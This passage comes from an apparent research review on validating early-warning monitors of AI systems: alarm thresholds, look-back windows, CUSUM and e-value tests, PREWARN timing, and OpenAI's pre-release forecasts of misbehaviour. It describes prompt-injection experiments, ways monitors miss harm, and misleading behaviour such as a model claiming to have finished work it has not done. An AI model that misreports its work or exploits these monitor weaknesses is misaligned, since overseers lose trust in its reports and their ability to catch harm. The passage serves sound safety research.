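Recent readings are also preferable because agents can change their approach during a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examines whether measures of a model's uncertainty can predict failure during long research tasks, and finds that readings taken midway have limited value. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their uncertainty about the first line indicated little about the final answer.

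Early measurements can still predict failure if they use a different signal. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes, simple formulas applied to a model's activations, to predict whether an agent would eventually fail its task. For one model on a text-based crafting task, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. For another model on a shopping task, it reached 0.59 after one round and 0.90 after three. Evaluators therefore have to find the shortest useful record separately for each model and task.

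Memory of earlier steps does not always help either. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors to predict when agents would fail their tasks, and compared a network that keeps a running summary of all previous steps with a simpler one that does not. Memory improved accuracy by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points on two sets of tasks and reduced it by 2.4 and 1.8 points on the other two.

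Whatever its length, the window must use only dates that the evaluator knows at the landmark time. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for machine bearings that appeared to give a median warning of 190 minutes. Its baseline ended at 20 per cent of each bearing's total lifetime, which nobody can know until the bearing has failed. Alarms clustered near that boundary, so the measured lead time was mostly the rest of the bearing's life, and longer-lived bearings always had longer leads. With a baseline fixed in clock time, the monitor still worked for six of the nine bearings, and their median lead was 1.5 minutes. A window can safely be set as a share of a training run's planned length, because the developer chooses that length in advance, but not as a share of the time to onset, which is unknown until the onset occurs.

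The evaluator should compare look-back lengths on the same runs at the same landmark times. Otherwise the longest window is tested on an easier set, because the runs that turn harmful early drop out. Suppose windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 readings have validation AUROCs of 0.74, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.77, with a standard error of 0.02. The five-reading window scores best, but a common rule is to take the shortest window within one standard error of the best score, which here is the three-reading window. This reduces the risk of choosing a longer window because of a lucky result.

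### How long a response takes

An alarm is useful only if someone can act before the harm. If confirming an alarm takes two hours, including a full behavioural test and human review, and training completes 60 steps an hour, the response gap is 120 steps. A developer could shorten the gap by pausing the run automatically at each alarm, but every false alarm would leave expensive computers idle. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, the gap has to end before its first irreversible action.

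A longer gap makes a correct forecast more useful but harder to make. Validation should count harm that begins within the gap as a case the system failed to prevent, rather than discarding the run or treating it as harmless. The average lead time is a poor substitute for this count. If five alarms have lead times of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50 steps, the average is 10 steps, but only one alarm leaves time for a ten-step response.

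Zhao and colleagues measured how the monitors' accuracy fell as the distance from the failure grew. They gave each monitor a stretch of log covering 10 per cent of the planned run and ending 2, 5 or 10 per cent before the failure. They took the same stretch from healthy runs for comparison. The table gives the AUROC.

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
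| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN (extends the curve only) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend between 0.05 and 0.08 either side, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. For the first three monitors, the drop between distances of 2 and 5 per cent is clearer than any change at longer distances. The columns also cover slightly different runs, because 14 of the 100 failures came too early to be included in the last column. Results vary widely between kinds of failure, which a single figure doesn't show. In one kind, a model drifts too far from its starting version during reinforcement learning. In a follow-up with the best numerical detector, the AUROC for this kind was 0.58 at a distance of 10 per cent and 0.43, which is below chance, at 15 per cent.

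These figures show how much information the log contains at a known distance from failure. A monitor in use does not know that distance. When Zhao and colleagues instead checked each run at up to four fixed points, using only what the log contained by then, the best monitor caught 41 per cent of the failures, with false alarms on about a fifth of the healthy runs. (A threshold on the drift from the starting version caught 51 per cent, but the researchers had used the same quantity to identify 38 of the 100 failures.)

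Other work on ordinary failures shows that a good detection rate can include many alarms that come too late. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a simple anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three of four sets of tasks, but on average it did so with only 4 to 8 per cent of the run left. *BAGEN* (2026) asked language models, during tasks that eventually failed, whether they could still finish within budget. After 60 per cent of the budget was gone, they still answered yes more than 70 per cent of the time, and their answers changed sharply only in the last 20 per cent.

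The recorded time of failure may also be later than the last moment when anyone could have prevented the failure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) counts a robot monitor's alarm as early if the attempt has run for less time than the fastest successful attempt took. By that standard, 48 per cent of failing attempts had an early alarm. The paper includes the caveat that an early alarm does not mean the robot could still have recovered. To find out whether an AI system could still recover, an evaluator would have to intervene at different points in comparable runs.

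The evaluator can estimate how much time a response needs from past incidents and rehearsals, but not from validation data. The gap can then be set to cover, say, nine in ten rehearsed responses, with accuracy also reported at shorter and longer gaps. If accuracy falls sharply at the required gap, that is a reason to speed up the response or find another signal, because reporting only the result for a shorter gap would hide the problem.

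### How far ahead to predict

A forecast with a longer horizon covers more onsets and can give earlier warning, but it is less specific. A forecast of "harm within 200 steps" gives little guidance on what to do in the next ten. Evaluators also have to follow each run for longer, so more runs end before anyone knows the outcome.

Huang and colleagues compared horizons on records of about 62,000 agent runs on four sets of tasks, including browsing websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench) and work at a computer's command line (TerminalBench). Each record came with a final verdict of success or failure. From that verdict they gave every step t of a run with T steps a label for horizon H:

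label = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

In a failed run of 20 steps, a horizon of 3 means steps 17 to 20 are labelled positive, while an unlimited horizon makes all 20 positive. The labels don't depend on when the agent made the mistake that caused the failure. If it made that mistake at step 5, steps 5 to 16 are still labelled negative with a horizon of 3.

The horizon changes both what is being predicted and how often it occurs. On TerminalBench, 7 per cent of steps were positive with a horizon of 3, and 76 per cent were positive with no limit. The main accuracy score, the area under the precision–recall curve, rose from 0.56 to 0.96, but random guessing would have scored about 0.07 and 0.76. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, and an evaluator who chose the horizon with the higher score would partly be choosing it because positive steps were more common.

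Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each horizon and set its alarm threshold to flag about 10 per cent of successful runs. The actual false-alarm rates ranged from 7 to 13 per cent. The table gives the share of failures caught and the average lead time as a share of the run's length. Missed failures count as a lead of zero.

| Tasks | Horizon (steps) | Failures caught | Average lead |
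|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| | 9 | 54.7% | 9.5% |
| | No limit | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| | 15 | 85.8% | 38.4% |
| | No limit | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| | 32 | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| | No limit | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| | 37 | 80.8% | 47.7% |
| | No limit | 87.9% | 62.3% |

The lead time grew with the horizon on all four sets of tasks. But between the 3-step horizon and the longest finite one, the share of failures caught fell on three sets and rose on WebArena. Huang and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon labels many steps as risky when the failure is still far off and the record shows little sign of it. These noisier labels make it harder to separate failing runs from successful ones at a fixed false-alarm rate.

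Removing the limit on the horizon raised detection again, possibly because the monitor no longer had to learn where the risky stretch began. The monitor could also do well by recognising hard tasks, because Huang and colleagues split the data by run and every task in the test set also appeared in training. If it had learned which tasks agents usually fail, it could raise an alarm at the first step without detecting anything wrong in the run itself. This would help most with an unlimited horizon, so the lead times measured that way are the least likely to hold on new tasks.

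The training-run study supports the same conclusion. In the test at fixed points, the boosted trees, which predicted failure at any time in the rest of the run, caught 41 per cent of failures with a median lead of 60 per cent of the planned run. A simpler formula that predicted failure only in the next 10 per cent of the run caught 35 per cent, with a median lead of 10 per cent. The methods differ in more than their horizons, so this comparison is only suggestive. Stopping a run whenever the trees raised an alarm would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs among the 100 failures, but lost the equivalent of 34 among the 200 healthy runs.

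The two studies predict failed tasks and failed training, not harmful behaviour, and an agent can do harm while completing its task. Huang and colleagues also checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as not changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on task failure would have learned to treat those 21 runs as good.

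An evaluator also has to decide how to score an alarm when the failure comes after the horizon has passed. Huang and colleagues count any alarm before the end of a failed run as a success, even if the horizon was 3 steps and the failure came 30 steps later. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts an alarm as false if no failure follows within the horizon. The second rule is better for validating a forecast that failure will occur within a set time, though the first makes sense if an early alarm leads to closer monitoring of the rest of the run.

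The forecast horizon should depend on the decision the forecast supports. If a developer runs a full behavioural test every 50 steps, the forecast has to cover the steps until the next test. The developer can then use validation data to check whether the forecast at that horizon has a better Brier score than a constant prediction of the base rate. If it doesn't, the developer needs more frequent full tests or a better signal.

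### Fixing the windows before the final test

Three options for each of the four lengths give 81 combinations, and the best of 81 will usually look better than it is. Record length also matters, because a longer run gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), a study of ordinary quality loss in networks that learn from unlabelled data, handles this by cutting each type of run at a fixed point before fitting anything. The researchers also disclose that they designed their second alarm procedure after seeing the results of the first. Under the new procedure, one signal gave more timely alarms, but only in one type of run, where it also gave false alarms in most of the runs that never declined.

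The following procedure leaves less room for such choices:

1. Rehearse the response to an alarm, and set the gap from the time it takes.
2. Set the horizon from the decision the forecast supports, such as whether to bring forward the next full test.
3. Write down a few candidate intervals and look-back windows, the rule for recording an onset, the point at which to cut long records, and the score that will decide between candidates. A suitable score is the share of onsets with an alarm at least g steps earlier, at a fixed false-alarm rate.
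4. Compare the candidates on validation runs, keeping all the checkpoints of a run together. Choose the least demanding candidate within one standard error of the best, then repeat the comparison on random resamples of whole runs. If the winner keeps changing, the data cannot distinguish the candidates, and the simplest will do.
5. Fix the four lengths, refit the forecasting formula on the runs used so far, and record everything with a date.
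6. Score the forecast once on unseen runs. Report how many onsets fell inside the response gap, and give results for the other gaps and horizons as secondary findings that still need confirming.

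## Setting the alarm threshold and timing the alarm

After fixing the windows, the evaluator still has to decide how high the signal, or the risk estimated from it, must rise before it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs, and catches them sooner, but it also raises more false alarms. (This threshold is separate from the line that defines the outcome, such as the 6 per cent of misaligned answers that made a checkpoint dangerous in the trait-space study.)

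### Limiting false alarms or missed cases

A common way to set the threshold is to use a false-alarm budget. The evaluator takes validation runs that stayed harmless, notes the highest value the signal reached in each, and picks the lowest threshold that at most, say, 5 per cent of those values exceed. This makes sense when people have to review every alarm and have limited time. But the rule does not limit how many harmful runs go unnoticed.

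A strict budget takes a lot of harmless runs to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, an evaluator needs at least 59 independent harmless runs, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. For a budget α and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the minimum number is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets no threshold when there are fewer cases than this. The trait-space monitor raised no alarms in the 12 test runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the false-alarm rate per run could be as high as 22 per cent.

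If a miss would be very serious, the evaluator can instead limit the share of harmful runs that go undetected and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. That rate can be very high. In the invented example of 200 training runs, 6 of the 40 harmful runs (15 per cent) had the lowest forecast, 5 per cent, so keeping missed cases below 10 per cent would mean raising an alarm for all 200 runs. This rule also requires many harmful validation runs, which are usually harder to obtain than harmless ones.

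### Weighing the costs

Both rules fix one error rate and leave the other to chance. An evaluator who can put a rough cost on each error can balance them. Suppose a system has a risk p of turning harmful. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is the better choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives the same ratio for a medical test, where a threshold of 5 per cent treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A threshold of 30 per cent lowers that ratio to about 2.3.

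C_miss should include only the damage that an alarm would have prevented. If the alarm comes so late that acting on it prevents only half the damage, the ratio falls from 19 to 9.5 and the threshold rises to 9.5 per cent.

Setting the threshold by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm works only with calibrated forecasts. In the example of 200 runs, 50 runs had a forecast of 30 per cent, but only 10 of them turned harmful. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25 per cent, so the evaluator would flag all 50. Preventing the 10 harms would justify 30 false alarms, but the evaluator would raise 40. A correct forecast of 20 per cent would have avoided this loss because it falls below the threshold.

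### How many alarms are correct

Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems will turn harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 harmful systems and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, are correct. With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of correct alarms is

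d × b / ( d × b + f × (1 − b) )

If half of the systems were harmful, as in many benchmarks, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A second test can reduce false alarms. If the evaluator ran a full behavioural test on the 67 flagged systems, with the same error rates and independent errors, about 16 harmful systems and two or three harmless ones would remain. Roughly 87 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be correct, but the number of missed harmful systems would rise from two to about four. The improvement would be smaller if both tests tended to make the same mistakes.

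A monitor that is wrong about three-quarters of the time can still be worth using. Net benefit compares it with the two policies that need no monitor, always acting and never acting. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of this measure, dates the approach to 2006 and gives an example of why doctors need it. Of two prostate cancer models that it compares, one had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was less well calibrated, so those two measures could not settle which to use. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies net benefit to screening for opioid misuse, gives the formula as

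net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms among n cases, and p_t is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. The formula converts false alarms into the same unit as harmful cases caught. The table applies the formula to the example, per 1,000 systems.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | p_t | Using the monitor | Always acting | Never acting |
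|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | −6.5 | −470 | 0 |
| 19 times | 5% | 15.4 | −31.6 | 0 |
| 99 times | 1% | 17.5 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 18.0 | 19.0 | 0 |

Using the monitor is the best option when p_t is between 0.2 per cent, the risk among unflagged systems (2 in 933), and 27 per cent, the risk among flagged systems. This range corresponds to a miss being between about 2.7 and 466 times as bad as a false alarm. If misses are less serious than that, the developer should ignore its alarms, and if they are more serious, the developer should treat every system as dangerous.

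Few developers could state this ratio exactly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. The evaluator should choose that range before seeing the results, because a wide enough range will usually include some ratio at which the monitor looks good.

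### Looking more than once

So far each system has had one chance to trigger an alarm. A monitor that checks a run at 12 checkpoints has 12 chances, and if each check, or look, has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹² = 0.46

Readings from the same run are usually correlated, which lowers the false-alarm rate over the whole run. If all 12 readings gave identical results, that rate would be 5 per cent. Without knowing how the readings are related, the evaluator knows only that it lies between 5 and 60 per cent. Gao points out that neither the AUROC nor the false-alarm rate for single readings can narrow this range, because two monitors with identical results on single readings can have very different false-alarm rates over a whole run.

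The simplest correction is to divide the false-alarm budget equally among the looks, which allows 0.42 per cent for each. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent however correlated the looks are, but it makes harm harder to detect. With normally distributed noise, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the harmless average. The chance that a harmful shift of two standard deviations triggers an alarm at any one look then falls from 64 to 26 per cent.

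If the readings are strongly correlated, that correction is stricter than necessary. Setting the threshold from the highest reading in each harmless run avoids the problem, because those maximums already reflect the correlation. The threshold is valid only for runs with a similar number of readings, so a developer who starts testing twice as often has to set it again.

### Adding up weak evidence

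A threshold on single readings ignores a run of slightly high values. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, adds them up:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t − 1) + log[ p₁(x(t)) / p₀(x(t)) ] ), with an alarm when S(t) ≥ h

Here p₁ is the probability density of a reading after the onset, and p₀ is the density before it. Readings typical of harm raise the sum, and readings typical of harmless behaviour lower it, but never below zero. For a signal with a standard deviation of 1 whose average rises from 0 to 1 at the onset, the logarithm is x − 0.5.

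| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading x | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

With h = 3, the chart raises an alarm at the seventh look, although no single reading was above 1.64, the 5 per cent threshold for one look. If the readings are independent, an unchanged signal would cause a false alarm about once every 120 looks, and a real shift of this size would take about six looks to detect. A threshold on single readings, set to give false alarms equally often, would take about 12 looks to detect the same shift. But for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, the single-reading threshold is at least as fast.

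There is a limit to how fast any such method can be. If γ is the average number of looks between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each reading provides after the onset (the average of the logarithm above), then for large γ the shortest possible average delay is about

ln γ / D

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this to an ordinary failure, in which a model starts making claims that its source text does not support. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a neural network combined with a CUSUM, caught only 24 per cent of onsets and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. The detectors compared at this false-alarm rate caught between 21 and 40 per cent of onsets. This false-alarm rate is not strict, because responses averaged about 120 tokens and a harmless response would therefore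 contain about one false alarm.

Most of the gain in speed came from using a more flexible score. With a simple linear score, the alarm took 30.8 tokens. The more flexible score cut this by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores over time cut it by another 4.5.

Correlated readings are a serious problem for a CUSUM because it counts much of the same evidence again with each new reading. In Itkin's data, scores on neighbouring tokens correlated at 0.94, and raising the threshold h reduced false alarms far less than the theory for independent readings predicts. The standard correction for correlation predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, but the actual delay was 11.5. An evaluator should therefore choose h by testing the chart on complete harmless runs.

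A CUSUM can also warn of a behaviour before it starts. In a 2026 study cited by De Negri and colleagues, Duan and colleagues used one to predict repetition loops in reasoning models. It raised an alarm before 64 to 76 per cent of the loops, but with false-alarm rates of 24 to 34 per cent.

### Spending an error budget

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check the results of a clinical trial before it ends. Lan and DeMets proposed in 1983 that they decide in advance how quickly to use up the permitted error. Let u be the share of the planned run completed so far, and let A(u) be the part of the budget that the monitor may have spent by then, rising from 0 to α. The threshold at look k is set by

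P( first alarm at look k | harmless ) = A(u_k) − A(u_{k−1})

If the budget is 5 per cent and the evaluator looks after each quarter of a run, A(u) = 0.05u allows 1.25 per cent at each look. Clinical trials often reserve most of the budget for the end, to avoid stopping early on a chance result. An evaluator monitoring for safety has reason to use more of it at the start, since an early alarm leaves more time to respond. A(u) = 0.05√u does this, allowing 2.5 per cent at the first look, then 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 per cent. The evaluator can later add or reschedule looks, provided that the signal's values do not influence their timing.

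When looks are correlated, a harmless run that didn't trigger the alarm at the first look probably won't at a similar second one, so the evaluator has to lower the second threshold to use that look's share of the false-alarm budget. The evaluator can find the right thresholds from harmless validation runs by setting the first so that 2.5 per cent of the runs cross it, removing those runs, and setting the next so that another 1 per cent of the original number cross. This takes many runs, because a share of 0.7 per cent is only about one run in 150.

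### Tests that are valid at any step

An error-spending plan needs a known length, but many agent tasks have none. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a test that an evaluator can check after every step and stop at any time. It compares how probable the whole sequence of scores so far is in failing and in successful runs:

M(t) = p_fail( s₁, …, s_t ) / p_success( s₁, …, s_t ), with an alarm when M(t) ≥ 1/α

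To keep the chance of a false alarm in a successful run to at most 5 per cent, the alarm should go off when M(t) reaches 20, meaning that the sequence of measurements so far is 20 times as probable in failing runs as in successful ones. M(t) behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the run will fail. If the run is successful, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for a run of any length.

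The test works with correlated scores as long as it uses the probability of the whole sequence in failing runs and in successful runs. Suppose each of five scores is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. If the scores are independent, M is 2⁵ = 32, which is enough for an alarm. If the last four merely repeat the first, they add no evidence and M is 2, so an evaluator who still multiplied all five would raise an unwarranted alarm.

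This test works better for runs that were heading for failure from the start than for runs that go wrong late. If each of the first ten scores halves M, M falls to about 0.001 and must then rise about 20,000-fold to trigger an alarm. A CUSUM avoids this because its sum never drops below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm if a harmless run goes on long enough.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from past runs, using a classifier at each step. If those estimates are wrong, the limit of 1/α no longer guarantees anything. They therefore also offer a version that sets the threshold from the highest values of M in successful validation runs. The outcome in their work is again an ordinary failure, an incorrect final answer from an agent.

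### A simple threshold with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* whether a monitor needs such an elaborate test. Their monitor takes a safety score from a separate model at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They set that threshold on labelled validation outputs in one of two ways.

The less strict way keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the validation sets that the evaluator might have drawn. If k of n safe outputs raise an alarm, the threshold has to satisfy

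(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. The stricter way keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share δ of possible validation sets. The difference is considerable. With 100 safe outputs and a 5 per cent limit, the average guarantee allows four false alarms in the validation set. An exact binomial calculation for the stricter guarantee, with δ also at 5 per cent, allows only one. Applied to unsafe outputs, the same methods can limit missed cases instead. Sadhuka and colleagues note that their test can do this too if the evaluator swaps the roles of failing and successful runs.

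Both guarantees assume that the validation outputs and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New kinds of users or prompts, or a change to the model, can break this assumption. The guarantees also cover only the average over all safe outputs, so one group of users could have far more false alarms than another.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the simple monitor on mathematics problems, on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and on single replies to harmful requests. It stayed within its false-alarm limits in every test. The e-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its limit on one of the two mathematics models, at the 5 and 10 per cent settings. The simple monitor detected about as many wrong solutions as the e-valuator with a validated threshold and flagged them sooner, about halfway through the solution. This partly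 conflicts with the results of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found their method better than a threshold on the raw score.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. For the single replies, the researchers used a model trained to spot harm token by token, and the monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs. For the conversations, they used a general-purpose safety filter, and no method's detection rate reached 80 per cent. For mathematics, replacing the score with the model's own confidence, which takes almost no effort to collect, cut detection from over 90 per cent to about 50 per cent at a false-alarm limit of 30 per cent.

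These results do not show that the monitor gives early warnings. Schirmer and colleagues labelled whole outputs as safe or unsafe, and measured delay as the share of an output produced before a correct alarm. An alarm halfway through could therefore have come before or after the harm began.

### A budget that did not hold

Gao tested whether thresholds carry over to new cases when the outcome is harmful. An agent built on the Qwen2.5-7B model read a tool's output in which an attacker had planted instructions. Before the agent's next action, a probe on the model's activations predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case.

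One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across attempts, but with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The two main monitors that used activations each missed at least 36 of the 38. At the 10 per cent budget, they caught more than half but raised false alarms in 19 and 20 per cent of cases, about twice the permitted rate. If the validation and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent or more would have been about 0.2 per cent. The test cases involved the same model but new user tasks.

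Activation monitors can still work in some settings. On a set of high-stakes requests, a monitor combining activations with the text had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 64 per cent of cases at the 5 per cent budget, with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms. The ten-attempt design is also demanding, and a system that attempts each task only once would have different error rates.

The monitor with the highest AUROC can also be the wrong choice. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent budget its detection rate rose from 78 to 81 per cent and its false-alarm rate fell from 9 to 7 per cent. The same training reduced detection at the 5 per cent budget.

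### Scoring alarms against the onset

None of these tests measures whether the alarm came before the failure. De Negri and colleagues designed a procedure called PREWARN to measure this. It sets the threshold on validation data to meet a chosen error limit, runs the monitor with that threshold on unseen responses, and compares each response's first alarm with the labelled onset of failure.

They applied it to repetition loops in three open models: Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, and all answers to the same prompt were kept on the same side of the data split. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every label in the test data. Between 3 and 9 per cent of the main test responses ended in a loop.

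Some alarms will come before the onset by luck, especially when the onset is late. PREWARN therefore includes a comparison with random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability q. For response lengths T and a false-alarm budget β, q has to satisfy

average of [ 1 − (1 − q)^T ] over harmless responses = β

The table compares probes that read one layer of each model with these random alarms.

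| Model | False-alarm budget | Loops with an alarm | Of these, alarm before onset | Same share for random alarms | Median lead time (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1% | 98% | 43% | 22% | −38 |
| | 5% | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 |
| | 10% | 100% | 75% | 28% | 253 |
| Llama | 1% | 97% | 18% | 32% | −250 |
| | 5% | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 |
| | 10% | 100% | 72% | 37% | 368 |
| Mistral | 1% | 89% | 8% | 15% | −300 |
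| | 5% | 99% | 26% | 17% | −108 |
| | 10% | 99% | 38% | 20% | −57 |

The probes warned before most loops on Apertus and Llama at the 5 and 10 per cent budgets, but did not do so on Mistral at any of the three budgets (1, 5 and 10 per cent). Tightening the budget to 1 per cent barely reduced the number of loops detected on Apertus and Llama, but it made both probes detect loops late instead of warning of them early.

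The comparison with random alarms can mislead because it leaves out loops that had no alarm. On Llama at the 1 per cent budget, random alarms came before the loop in 32 per cent of the loops they flagged, compared with 18 per cent for the probe, but they flagged only 7 per cent of all loops. As a share of all loops, the probe warned before about 18 per cent and random alarms before about 2 per cent. The share of all loops is the better measure for validation because it counts loops without an alarm as failures to warn.

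AUROC reflected almost none of these differences in timing. De Negri and colleagues compared four monitors on Apertus with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000. One flagged only the last token of any response that reached the length limit, so it could never give a warning. The other three differed more than threefold in the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that they flagged. The researchers also rearranged the scores within each response, which left its highest score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Depending on the arrangement, between about 1 and 96 per cent of first alarms came before the onset.

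Evaluators should therefore choose a monitor by how well it warns on validation data. Across 27 ways of training the probe, ranking by validation AUROC had a correlation of only 0.33 with ranking by the share of tokens flagged before the onset on test data. Ranking by that same measure on validation data had a correlation of 0.94. But the measure also rises if a probe flags more tokens everywhere. Training small add-ons to the Apertus model along with the probe raised it from 19 to 52 per cent, while the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose only from 66 to 70 per cent.

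A common way to suppress false alarms is to wait for several flags in a row. This allows a lower threshold for the same false-alarm budget, but it delayed the alarm in tests by De Negri and colleagues. When they required 64 consecutive flagged tokens instead of one, the median lead time of the Apertus probe with add-ons fell from 214 to 177 tokens. On Mistral, the alarms of all three probes came 6 to 36 tokens later. The lower threshold flagged more tokens before the onset, but the monitor had to wait for an unbroken run of them.

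The thresholds worked well on new prompts of familiar kinds, where false-alarm rates were between 4.5 and 5.6 per cent. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the probes had not seen, the rates fell below 1 per cent. But a threshold can be too strict for new material, and the probes without add-ons also gave fewer early warnings on these questions. They warned before only 20 per cent of the loops they flagged on Llama and 12 per cent on Mistral.

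Repetition loops are an ordinary failure whose onset is unusually easy to identify, but the reviewers still moved the labelled onset in 8 to 26 per cent of the loops they confirmed. On Apertus, 10 of 139 labels had been 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made some late alarms look early. The onset of deception or power-seeking is likely to be harder to identify, so anyone who applies PREWARN to harmful behaviour should have people check the onset labels and report how much the lead times depend on them.

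## Comparing forecasts with behaviour after release

In the alarm tests above, the researchers already had the records they used to score their monitors, so only their own discipline kept the results from influencing the method. A forecast made before a model's release is a harder test because nobody can fit it to behaviour that has not happened yet. The result means little unless the evaluator settles the forecast, what counts as the outcome, and the scoring method before anyone sees the outcome.

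Suppose a developer forecasts 20 harmful replies per 100,000, and the real rate is 18 in the first fortnight after release and 40 in the second. Someone who has seen these results can make the forecast look accurate by choosing the first fortnight or justifying a more lenient judge. If the forecast still looks poor, they can compare it with a weaker rival forecast. Each choice may be defensible and made in good faith. A preregistration, a dated public record of the plan, removes these choices or at least lets readers see which ones changed.

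### OpenAI's simulated releases

The study of ChatGPT by Williams and colleagues comes close to this standard. Its method has five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from the current model's recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each category, and use the share of replies that the judge flags as the forecast.
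5. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and report how accurate the forecasts were.

The four releases were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excludes business accounts, conversations with attachments, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as help with violence. The other nine mostly cover misleading behaviour, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

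The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation would forecast the 20 rates better than a no-change baseline, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous release.
- It would also do better than forecasts based on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had previously led OpenAI's models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in at least about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic.

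The outcome window ran from 7 to 21 days after release. For each category, the researchers scored the forecast rate p against K flagged replies among N real ones:

score = −[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

A lower score is better, and the best forecast for any set of data is the real rate, K/N. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if a single case occurred, so the researchers converted counts into forecasts using (K + ½) / (N + 1).

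A given proportional error receives a larger penalty when the behaviour is more common. The penalty for underestimating a rate threefold is about 100 times as large at 300 cases per 100,000 as at 3. The average penalty over 20 categories therefore depends mostly on common behaviours, such as inventing facts, and very little on rare ones, such as supporting extremism, however serious they are. An evaluator who cares more about the rare ones would have to give them more weight in the scoring rule beforehand.

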